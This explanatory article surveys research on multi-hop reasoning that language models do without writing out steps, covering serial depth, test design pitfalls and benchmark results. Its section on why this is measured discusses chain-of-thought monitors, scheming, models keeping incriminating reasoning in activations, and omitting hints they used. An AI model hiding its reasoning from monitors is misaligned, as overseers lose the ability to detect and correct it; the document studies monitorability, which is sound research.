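# Tests of multi-step reasoning that language models do without writing it out

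## What it means to reason without writing the steps out

Latent reasoning is researchers' name for the intermediate steps that a language model computes internally, without writing them down, to reach an answer. A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They solve harder problems when they write out their working first. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* recounts that Nye and colleagues described this practice in 2021 as "scratchpad" and Wei and colleagues in 2022 as "chain-of-thought". The later name stuck and is usually shortened to CoT. To study latent reasoning, researchers make the model answer at once, a condition called no-CoT, and record which problems it can still solve. These include calculations, planning puzzles and questions that require combining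 several facts.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or other symbols from a fixed list, and represents each token as a row of numbers called activations. It then processes these rows in stages called layers. Each layer changes the rows for all the tokens and passes them to the next layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe an example network with a list of 151,936 tokens, 2,048 numbers in each row, and 28 layers.

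Each layer does two kinds of work. Attention lets the row at one position draw on the rows at earlier positions, so by the end of the phrase "the age at which Tesla died" the last row can carry information about Tesla. The rest of the layer processes each row by itself. Earlier research, which *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) builds on, suggests that a model stores any given fact mostly in this second part of a few neighbouring layers. Nearly all leading models use this design, which is called the transformer.

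A forward pass is one run through the network from the bottom layer to the top, and it produces one token. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. Within a pass, information moves only upward, so a result computed in the 25th layer cannot reach the 5th. It can reach the lower layers only if the network outputs it as a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare written reasoning to working memory.

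TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* retells an analogy from researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. A person solving a problem at a blackboard loses all memory every ten seconds and may write down a single word before each lapse. After many lapses the board holds a string of useful words, but none of them records the ten seconds of thinking before it. A language model's written reasoning works similarly. Each token carries a result forward, while the computation that produced it stays in the activations.

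### One question answered both ways

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

A model that is allowed to write out its steps will produce something like "Tesla died at the age of 86. The element with atomic number 86 is radon." The pass that produces "86" only has to recall one fact. The number is then part of the text, so it enters the bottom layer on every later pass, as the words of the question do. When the model names the element, attention picks up the 86, and all the layers can be used to match the atomic number to a name.

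A model that must answer at once writes only "Radon". Everything now has to fit below the top layer of the pass that starts that word. Somewhere in the lower or middle layers the network has to get from "the age at which Tesla died" to 86, keep the 86 as a pattern of activations, and let layers further up turn it into an element. The number never appears on the page. (If "Radon" takes more than one token, later passes add the rest of the word, but the opening token has in most cases already settled the answer.)

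A hop is one fact lookup in a chain where each lookup needs the result of the one before, so this is a two-hop question. The unstated middle answer, here 86, is called the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They check whether the network identifies Stevie Wonder from the description and whether it then uses its stored information about his mother.

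Because a pass goes through the layers in order, the network can combine two facts only if the one it needs first is stored in an earlier layer than the other. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". Suppose the network stores the fact that John Lennon performed the song in its 20th layer, and the fact that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono in its 10th. By the time the network retrieves Lennon's name, the pass is already beyond the layer that could have supplied Ono's. The model may answer correctly when asked about each fact separately and still be unable to combine them in one pass. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a workable order, and more than half if the network keeps copies of some facts in several layers. The order stops mattering when the model writes "John Lennon" first.

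A correct answer such as "Radon" or "Yoko Ono" may not show that a model reasoned through the steps, because the model could have memorised the answer to the whole question. Test designers put much of their effort into ruling this out.

### Steps in sequence and steps side by side

Some problems have parts that the network can work on at the same time. In a variation on the example, the model must add the age at which Tesla died (86) to the atomic number of oxygen (8). Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do both in the same layers at different positions in the text. The addition has to wait for both results. If the model must also name the element whose atomic number is the sum, 94 (plutonium), that step has to wait for the addition. The problem then has four operations, but its longest chain of dependent steps is three.

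Researchers call steps serial when each needs the result of the one before, and parallel when they can run at the same time. Transformers do a great deal of computation in parallel. The LessWrong post compared the two by asking models either to add up the answers to several unrelated questions or to follow a chain with the same number of hops. Models did better at the adding, but the gap was smaller than the post's author had expected.

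The number of layers in a model limits how many sequential steps it can perform in one forward pass. Extra text in the prompt gives the model more room for parallel computation, but almost none for a longer chain of steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined this limit as a quantity that can be calculated. They treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each with at most two inputs. They measure the longest path through the circuit from one readable token to the next that doesn't pass through another. Many circuits can compute the same thing, so they use the one whose longest path is shortest, excluding impractically large circuits. The length of that path is the opaque serial depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only ten, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then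 add the results in pairs, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds on opaque serial depth range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest, with the text at its maximum length.

Those figures do not mean that a model can reason through thousands of steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a closely related measure, and a longer write-up from their organisation, Redwood Research, gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers. With 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the rule gives 82 elementary operations per layer. A depth in the thousands is therefore equivalent to perhaps a few dozen layers of sequential work, and a single fact lookup may take several layers. Only experiments can show how many hops or moves a model can make within that depth. Sheffield and colleagues also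 find that, across models with public weights, depth mostly follows the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, offers some reason to think that depth matters for planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, a formal model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, an ordinary computer can solve the planning problem for such processes in reasonable time, but a shallow circuit cannot. The result describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it does not give the number of moves a particular network can look ahead.

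All of this assumes the standard design. A looped transformer instead sends the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token, and every loop adds depth, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as a stack of 120. Some experimental models feed their activations straight back to the bottom layer, with no token in between, so depth grows with every such step. Such designs were long confined to research papers, but in September 2026 Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covered the use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The safety researchers Fortune quoted worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Redwood Research notes that overseers can learn substantially less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of OpenAI's earlier models.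 It considers greater depth a plausible contributor but says the cause is unclear.

### Where a model's facts and habits come from

How well a model combines facts depends partly on how it acquired them, and four terms recur in the experiments.

In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, until it predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, sometimes to shape how it answers and sometimes, in experiments, to teach it new facts. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts several solved examples into the prompt before the real question, and the model follows their pattern without any change to its weights. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers reached through long written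 reasoning.

Before reasoning training became common, people got models to write a chain of thought by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". Models with reasoning training write one without being asked. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so the chain of thought can contain things that a polished reply would leave out, which is why it interests people who supervise AI systems.

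### Why people measure it

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour before or after the model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested such monitors in 24 environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. The behaviour that worries researchers most is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

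Whether a monitor could catch a scheming model depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to think out loud from the *necessity* of doing so. Propensity can change with training or with the model's awareness that someone is reading, while necessity comes from the architecture. If severe harms take long planning, and long planning exceeds what one forward pass can hold, then the model has to do some of the planning in text. People can read that text by default because pretraining on human writing gave the tokens their ordinary meanings.

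Proponents of that argument acknowledge that each of its steps can fail. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and even on a hard task, a model might write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Models already leave out some reasoning that they don't need to write down. In tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, summarised by TecnoAndroid, researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint had swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Using a hint takes very little reasoning, so the result fits the distinction between reasoning that models write out from habit and reasoning that they need to write out, but it does not show that a model could leave out an elaborate plan in the same way.

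How much reasoning fits into a single forward pass also changes as models improve. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and found that a smaller model made to reason longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. One explanation is that a larger network does more of the reasoning inside its activations. OpenAI trained each size only once, and one of the models fell well off the trend, so the finding is suggestive at best. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI used performance without written steps as a stand-in for monitorability, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Models that predict text better also reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain architectural changes. The team expects monitoring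 to get harder as models scale.

Calculated depth is an upper limit, so it can't show how much of the available depth a trained model uses. Measuring that requires tests in which the model has to answer at once. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called for such tests on reasoning-heavy problems and on tasks where a model acts as an agent. Most existing tests use much simpler material, including Tesla's age and the periodic table.

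## How a test without written steps is run, and how it misleads

A researcher testing a model without written steps has to make it answer immediately and then work out what a right or wrong answer means, and both are harder than they look.

### Getting a bare answer

The simplest way to run a test without written steps is to tell the model to give only the answer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models mathematics problems with the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried several wordings by hand and settled on a fill-in-the-blank prompt, which gives the model a sentence with a gap at the end and tells it to write only what goes in the gap. A model that has only been pretrained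 doesn't need this instruction, because it continues the unfinished sentence.

Some companies also let the tester write the first words of the model's reply, which researchers call prefilling. If the reply already begins with "Answer:", the natural next token is the answer. Greenblatt prefilled the replies of Anthropic's models this way and, where a company did not allow prefilling, put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) combined the prefill with a setting that turns reasoning off.

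Models trained to reason usually do their working in a thinking block, which is text between two special markers that comes before the reply. A tester who controls the whole text can write this block for the model. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one group that left the block empty and another that put in a short statement that the thinking was over. Testers who use a model through a company's service can't always do this, but the service may let them turn thinking off or set reasoning effort to none.

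None of these settings stops a model from reasoning in the reply itself. The template in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) fills the thinking block with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and closes it, but the prompt still asks the model to reason step by step. That suits a study of short written reasoning but would invalidate a no-CoT test. To prevent this, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) turned reasoning off in the settings and also replaced the step-by-step instruction with one that asked only for the final answer.

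Models may still write out their reasoning when their thinking mode is switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined what six widely used models wrote when they were supposed not to think. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether the text before each answer contained an actual step of inference, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. With thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. After a strict instruction to give only the answer was added, the share of bare answers to open-ended questions rose from almost none to about 40% across the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The written steps were probably helping the models answer correctly, so a benchmark score with "thinking off" is weak evidence of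 latent reasoning unless somebody has read the replies.

Lei and colleagues found it easiest to get answers without written steps from yes-or-no questions, harder with multiple-choice questions, and hardest with open-ended ones. But the question types that most easily produce such answers are also the easiest to guess. Yang and colleagues left out comparison questions because, with only two possible answers, it is hard to tell a guess from a deduction.

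Testers then have to decide how to handle replies that contain steps anyway. Yang and colleagues throw the question out if the bridge entity appears before the answer. Others count the reply as wrong, which lowers the score. Throwing the question out avoids that, but it could skew the sample if a model tends to write steps on the questions it finds hard. Balesni and colleagues constrained the output of the open models in their experiments to valid answers. When they compared commercial models, they left out reasoning models because they could not always suppress the chain of thought.

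### From answers to a score

Plain accuracy mixes up two failures. A model may miss a two-hop question because it can't combine the facts or because it never knew one of them. Press and colleagues separated the two with a measure they named the compositionality gap, which counts only questions whose single facts the model gets right when asked about each one separately:

compositionality gap = W / K

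K is the number of two-hop questions for which the model has learned both facts, and W is the number of those it still answers wrongly.

Latent composability, the measure that Yang and colleagues use, counts successes instead and removes suspicious questions first:

latent composability = R / K′

The tester removes from K any question the model can guess, meaning that the model still answers correctly when the tester deletes part of the question. The tester also removes questions where the model wrote out the intermediate step or listed several candidate answers. K′ is the set of questions that remain, and R is the number of questions in K′ that the model answers correctly without writing the bridge entity.

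An invented example shows how much these measures can differ on the same test. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions. The model knows both facts for 400 of them and answers 100 of those 400 correctly, so the compositionality gap is 300/400, or 75%. Of the 100 correct answers, 40 are guessable and 10 are unusable. Removing those 50 questions leaves 350, of which the model answered 50 correctly, so latent composability is about 14%. Suppose the model also answered 20 questions correctly without knowing one of the facts. Its plain accuracy is then 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. Those 20 answers should make the tester suspicious, since the model can hardly have combined facts it didn't know.

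Both measures can mislead in comparisons between models, because K differs from model to model. In the same invented case, a weaker model might get both facts right for only 100 questions, all about very famous people, and answer 30 of them correctly. It would score 30% against the stronger model's 14% because its questions were easier. Yang and colleagues therefore also report a comparative version, limited to questions where every model in the comparison gets both facts right and none could be guessing. This is fairer, though the shared questions are likely to lean towards facts that even weak models get right.

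### Right answers without the reasoning

Yang and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without working out the year. The test can mislead in this way when the head entity, the person or thing the question starts from, is associated with the answer.

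To break that link, the team kept only questions whose head entity and answer never appear in the same document, under any of their names. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers instead searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections. They also ran Google searches on the questions whose intermediate entity is a country, which models had answered unusually well. Removing every question whose head entity and answer appeared together anywhere on the web lowered the scores by an average of only about 3% of their value across the five models that had enough questions left.

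Researchers can search the training text of one small model, OLMo 7B, directly because all of it is public. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo knew both facts at some point in its training, had never seen the starting subject and the final answer together, and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both single facts. These numbers are tiny, but memorisation of the whole answer is very unlikely to explain them.

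Older tests had fewer safeguards. Press and colleagues built a dataset called Compositional Celebrities from questions they thought unlikely to appear in training text. Yang and colleagues searched one public text collection and found the starting entity and the answer together at least once for 85% of the questions, and for every question in three categories, including capital cities. They also made a version of their own test with the same mix of questions but no safeguards, and latent composability was about three times as high as with the safeguards.

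The filter removes genuine successes along with fake ones, so the two thirds of successes it discards are not necessarily all fake. A model may have seen the two ends of a question together in training and still have worked through the middle step, and facts that appear in the same documents may be easier to combine. The filter is useful for testing whether latent reasoning happens at all, but the resulting percentage is a poor estimate of how often models reason this way in ordinary use.

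Guessing needs a different safeguard. Yang and colleagues delete the name and ask about "the year the person was born". If the model still answers "United States", it was probably giving the most common answer, so they drop the question. Balesni and colleagues use the same kind of filter on real-world questions. Names can also reveal the answer. A model can place the University of Washington in the United States from its name alone, so Yang and colleagues have two older models guess countries from names and drop every case that either gets right. They keep Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, because neither model guesses her country.

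Some questions have fewer hops than they appear to have. "The 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model can treat it as another name for him, which leaves only one lookup in a question about his birthday. The test that includes the Tesla question leaves out such descriptions and uses question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

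Similar trouble arises outside fact chains. In *REALHOP* (2026), Tao, Yuan and colleagues study questions whose evidence is spread over a long text or several sources. They remove the evidence for one step from questions that a model has answered correctly, and measure how often the model fails to recover the answer. If it still succeeds, it did not need that step. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that in arithmetic, models often treat operations as if their order did not matter. Such a model would do well on a test full of additions and multiplications but go wrong on subtractions.

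Mathematics benchmarks can also mislead because their questions and answers are on the internet. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on past papers from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. Without writing any steps, the model got 80–90% right, and it did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that was solving the problems would do worse on the harder ones, so this pattern strongly suggests that it had memorized answers.

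Greenblatt then assembled 907 problems from less familiar sources, mainly the American middle-school contest MATHCOUNTS and Hungarian high-school competitions. Most were easy by comparison. Opus 4.5 answered 45% of them correctly without written steps, and its success rate fell smoothly as difficulty rose. The new set has flaws too. Greenblatt suspects that most of the problems appear somewhere in the training data, though probably not next to their answers, and estimates that fewer than 98% of the answer keys are correct.

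### Reasoning that the tester cannot see

Google provides no way to switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro. The study containing the Tesla question tested the model anyway by prefilling its reply through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Putting twenty worked examples in the prompt made such responses much rarer. This method can underestimate the model's ability to reason without written steps, because the model might have answered correctly without the reasoning it returned, or overestimate it, because some reasoning may take place without being reported.

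Some evidence suggests that the second error did not happen on a large scale. The tester allowed at most 20 tokens of output, which leaves little room for hidden working, and raising the limit a great deal did not change the results much. Gemini also scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, which it should have been able to manage with hidden working. The author still put the probability of a significant overestimate at a little under 10%, and only the companies that run the service could settle the question. This matters because Gemini 3 Pro has some of the highest scores on these tests.

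### Wrong answers from a capable model

Flaws in a test can lower scores as well as raise them. The most basic problems are a wrong answer key and a fact the model doesn't know, and testers can check for both by letting the model write its steps. On the set that includes the Tesla question, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% right with written reasoning and 99.7% on the single facts, so when it fails those questions without written steps, missing knowledge is rarely the reason.

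The prompt is harder to rule out as the cause of a low score. In one test, the model has to add two numbers it must recall, such as Euler's age at death and uranium's atomic number. With no worked examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered 64.7% of these questions correctly. Pasting the question in five times, still with no examples, raised the score to 84.7%. Adding ten worked examples to the five repeats raised it only to 85.7%. Nobody has explained why repetition makes up for missing examples, but a tester who had stopped at the first prompt would have underestimated the model by about 20 points.

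Adding examples to the prompt can change a test's results. Yang and colleagues used none because the choice of examples can bias the answers. Baherwani and colleagues tested how filler tokens, meaningless text placed between question and answer, affect Qwen3-235B's performance on four-digit multiplication. The kinds of filler that hurt performance most without examples helped most when the prompt included ten.

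A change in answer format alone can also ruin a score. A newer model in the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of the multiplications right with ten examples, but scored close to zero after filler made of animal or fruit names. It had stopped giving short answers and begun to write at length, so the low score doesn't measure its ability to multiply.

Some changes to a prompt's wording make no difference to the score. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler was there to give it extra space to process the problem, and a reader wondered whether that sentence had raised the score. Opus 4.5 scored about 51% on the competition problems with the sentence, without it, and when the prompt called the filler a distraction instead. Announcing the filler and then leaving it out gave 45.8%, about the same as never mentioning it. Yang and colleagues, in their fact tests, told Claude 3.5 Sonnet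 to think step by step but only internally, with a hint to work out the bridge entity first. This did not help either, as its latent composability was 6.1%, against 8.4% with the ordinary instruction.

Invented facts can cause a different kind of false failure. They are useful in tests because no model can have memorised them, but a model that learns them through fine-tuning may store them in a way that makes them hard to combine. Balesni and colleagues found that models that failed completely with two invented facts could often succeed when one of the two was real. Failure when both facts are invented is therefore weak evidence of how models handle what they learned in pretraining.

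### Which facts the test uses

Even properly run tests can give different results if they use different facts. On two-hop questions from the same set as the Tesla question, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%, both with filler. The author then kept only questions about better-known things, such as chemical elements and the order in which states joined the Union. Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini fell to 53%, which cut the gap between them from 29 points to one.

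Gemini's score may have dropped partly because the change also altered the worked examples in the prompt. The author's tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, a type of question missing from the easier set. If so, its lead on the original questions came more from quick recall of facts than from greater skill at chaining them.

Average scores on the dataset of Yang and colleagues have the same weakness. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of its 7,232 questions. It is a country in only 166, because the search for shared documents removed most of the country questions. The overall average is therefore close to the score on year questions, though models did far better on country questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset consisting mostly of country questions would have made the same models look much better.

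### Checking a result

A reader who comes across a no-CoT score can ask:

- Did anyone read the replies for written steps, and did the replies that had them count as wrong or drop out?
- Does the score cover only questions whose single facts the model knows? If it compares models, did they all face the same questions?
- Does the model still get the answer when the tester deletes the name or one of the steps?
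- Does accuracy fall as the problems get harder?
- How many worked examples were in the prompt, and did the tester try more than one prompt before reporting a failure?
- Are the facts real or invented, and does one type of question make up most of the set?
- How well does the same model do on the same questions when it may write its steps?

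## Two-step and three-step questions about real facts

Early tests suggested that larger models would not get better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Press and colleagues, who defined the compositionality gap, measured it in 2022 across several sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's main line of models before ChatGPT. Larger models answered more questions of both kinds, but they improved faster on single facts than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink. The models' real ability may have been lower than their scores, since they had probably memorised some of the answers.

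In November 2024 Yang and colleagues published the test that excludes such pairs, using the document search and guessing checks described above. The best models combined the facts in about 80% of the questions whose bridge entity was a country but only about 5% of those whose bridge entity was a year. The models did far better on the same questions when they wrote out their steps, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures.

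The 80% comes from the few country questions that survived the document search, but the difference is still large enough to need an explanation. It may be that models can easily retrieve further facts from "Israel" because there are only about two hundred countries and ordinary text contains many facts about each. Retrieving further facts from "1984" would be much harder, because the facts that belong to a year have little to do with one another. The internal evidence fits this at least loosely, since the network formed a recognisable representation of the bridge entity more often on the types of question that models answered well. However, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which the network retrieved the bridge entity correctly and the higher layers then failed to use it.

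By the end of 2024, a reader could conclude either that latent two-hop reasoning was real or that it barely existed, depending on which questions they considered. Balesni and colleagues called the evidence mixed and inconclusive, and used invented facts instead of real ones.

### Chains built from numbers

Yang and colleagues had to search billions of documents because their questions follow natural connections between people, places and dates. Greenblatt, who published the test with the Tesla question in January 2026, avoided most of that work by connecting unrelated facts. This is possible because a whole number that answers one question can serve as a position in another list.

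Most of the questions start from a number that the model must recall, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, the number of seats a US state has in Congress or in its own legislature, or the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. The model must then use that number to identify the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. The awards are Miss America, the acting Oscars and four of the Nobel Prizes. One two-hop question requires the model to name the Miss America of the year 1900 plus Tupac Shakur's age at death. Training documents probably don't answer that question directly.

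Longer chains add links from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from an award winner to the year or day of the month he or she was born. The day of the month is a number, so it can start another lookup. In one four-hop question, the model has to recall that magnesium is element 12, that Gerhart Hauptmann won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1912 and that he was born on the 15th, and then name the element with atomic number 15. No question uses the same type of link twice, so a chain can't go from oxygen to 8 and straight back to oxygen.

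With filler text after the question, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. Older models did much worse, with GPT-4 below 10% on two hops. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tried scored at or near chance, which is under 5% on this test.

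Accuracy fell by a larger proportion from three hops to four than from two to three. Gemini's success rate on three-hop questions was a little more than half its rate on two-hop questions. If the rate had fallen by the same proportion again, Gemini would have answered about a fifth of the four-hop questions correctly. An extra chance of error at each step would produce that kind of steady decline, whereas a model that runs out of layers would show a sudden drop. The results look more like a sudden drop, but three points on a curve are limited evidence, and questions of different lengths also use different mixtures of facts.

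### Two wagers on sums of facts

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, expected in January 2023 that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He created two questions about this on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. The easier one was whether a model could, by 2026, give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. For the harder one, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

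The rules of the easier market, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, allow only models that are recognisably transformers. Small design changes are allowed if they help about as much as a moderate increase in computing power or data. Gao also asked people not to post the answer in the comments, because it might end up in a model's training text.

Greenblatt asked recent models both questions, then wrote many more of the same form to check that the results were not specific to the famous ones. In these larger sets, the prompts for Opus 4.5 contained each question five times, and the prompts for Gemini 3 Pro had filler text after the question.

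| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's easier question | 100% | 100% |
| Other sums of two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gao's harder question | 0% | 80% |
| Other sums, with an element's name as the answer | 7.3% | 36.0% |

On the easier question, both models were right in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128, while Gemini's score fell from 80% to 20% when Greenblatt left out the filler. Gao's harder question is easy for its kind, because the number of faces on a cube is common knowledge and six is a small number to add. This probably explains much of the gap between Gemini's 80% on that question and its 36% on similar ones.

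Greenblatt thinks that both markets should count as "yes". The case for the easier one is strong, since Opus 4.5 gets it right without worked examples or repetition. The case for the harder one depends on a single model, Gemini, and a carefully written prompt. That prompt contained twenty worked examples, mainly to keep Gemini from reasoning, and Greenblatt suspects that the market was not meant to allow them. Gemini also answered correctly without them when the tester wrote a longer opening to its reply in advance. Gao's terms also called for the model's most likely answer, with the randomness in its choice of words set to zero, but at that setting Gemini always produced reasoning, which made the test invalid. Greenblatt then allowed a little randomness and discarded the attempts that contained reasoning, and all eight remaining answers were right.

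### Why adding is easier than chaining

Both of Gao's questions require recalling two numbers and adding them. The harder one also requires naming the element whose atomic number is the sum, which reduced Opus 4.5's accuracy from about six in seven to about one in fourteen. Near-perfect scores on single facts show that matching 86 to radon is not difficult by itself. It is difficult here because the model has to finish the addition first.

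In a sum, the network can recall both numbers in parallel, so the order of the layers that store them doesn't matter, as it does in a chain. If Euler's age comes out of the 10th layer and uranium's atomic number out of the 20th, attention can collect both in later layers. Sums suit the shape of today's transformers better than chains do. Rohin Shah described these models on a podcast as "wide but shallow", according to *opaque serial depth*, a web page on the same idea of depth.

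The harder sums therefore have a longest chain of three dependent steps, and Gemini scores about the same on them (36%) as on three-hop questions (34%). The two sets contain different facts, so the similarity may be luck, but the length of the longest chain seems to predict difficulty better than the total number of facts. Both sets need three facts per question, but the harder sums also need an addition, while the three-hop chains need at most a trivial one.

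Still, the addition is part of the difficulty. Greenblatt asked models to add between two and ten recalled numbers and expected them to get about half of the five-number sums right, but they did worse. Adding several numbers takes several steps, even when the network adds them efficiently in pairs, and every number has to be exactly right.

The errors differ as well. On sums of six numbers, with a median correct total of 288, Gemini came within ten of the right total 75% of the time. Its totals also tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left a number out. A wrong total may therefore come from a mostly correct calculation. In a chain of facts, wrong answers usually aren't close to the right one. If a model gets magnesium's atomic number wrong, it will look up the wrong prize winner, and the remaining steps will have nothing to do with the question.

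### When the facts are in the prompt

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from recalling facts, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop that listed all the possible entries, such as each year with its physics laureate. The model then only had to find the matching line in one table and use the result to look up the next. When the prompt contained the question and the tables several times, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. No model in the study could answer four-hop questions from memory.

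Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for at least three dependent steps, if each step is simple. Looking something up in a table is simple for a transformer because attention does it directly. From the row that holds "1912", attention locates the earlier place in the text where "1912" appears and copies what is next to it. Attention works in every layer, so the order of the steps makes little difference, whereas a remembered fact is available in only a few layers.

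Repetition probably helps because information in a transformer flows only from earlier text to later text. When the model first processes a table, it may not yet have seen the question or the other tables, but every line of the second copy can draw on everything in the first. In principle, the model could combine facts from different tables before it reaches the question again, so that its representation of the magnesium line already includes the name of the 1912 laureate. It would do this for all the lines at the same time, leaving fewer steps to complete afterward. Greenblatt's experiment does not show whether Opus 4.5 does this.

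*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar result with more varied facts. It tested 15 models with public weights, with reasoning switched off, on chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The chains use 30 kinds of relation, including director, founder, father and year of birth, and run from one hop to six, with 200 chains of each length. When the model had to rely on memory, the researchers kept only chains whose single facts it knew. When the facts were in the prompt, they gave every person and place an invented name so that the model couldn't use memory. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right one from its start.

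The detailed results cover three families of large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. With the facts in the prompt, all of these models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. From memory, they got 37–64% of the two-hop questions right and no more than 12% of the four-hop questions. Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell on longer chains. Kimi, the strongest, fell from 99% on three hops to 81% on four, 58% on five and 29% on six, and DeepSeek did no better than guessing by five.

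The models did best when the prompt contained the facts under their real names, so that they could use both memory and the prompt. On six hops they scored 36–71% this way, against 2–6% from memory alone and 4–29% from the prompt alone. Memory may supply a link that the model would otherwise have to find in the text. Real names may also make the right ending easier to guess, since a question about the director of a French film is likely to lead to other French people. The invented names rule this out, so those scores measure chaining more cleanly.

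Reliable lookup in a table doesn't extend to searching a network. *ImplicitHop* also includes random networks, written out in the prompt as a list of connected pairs of labels. Models could nearly always name a direct neighbour of a given label, but when they had to name a label exactly two connections away, the three families were right only 9–40% of the time. Each year in a table of laureates leads to one name, but each label in a random network has several neighbours, so the model has to follow one of them onwards and check that the label it reaches isn't also a direct neighbour of the start.

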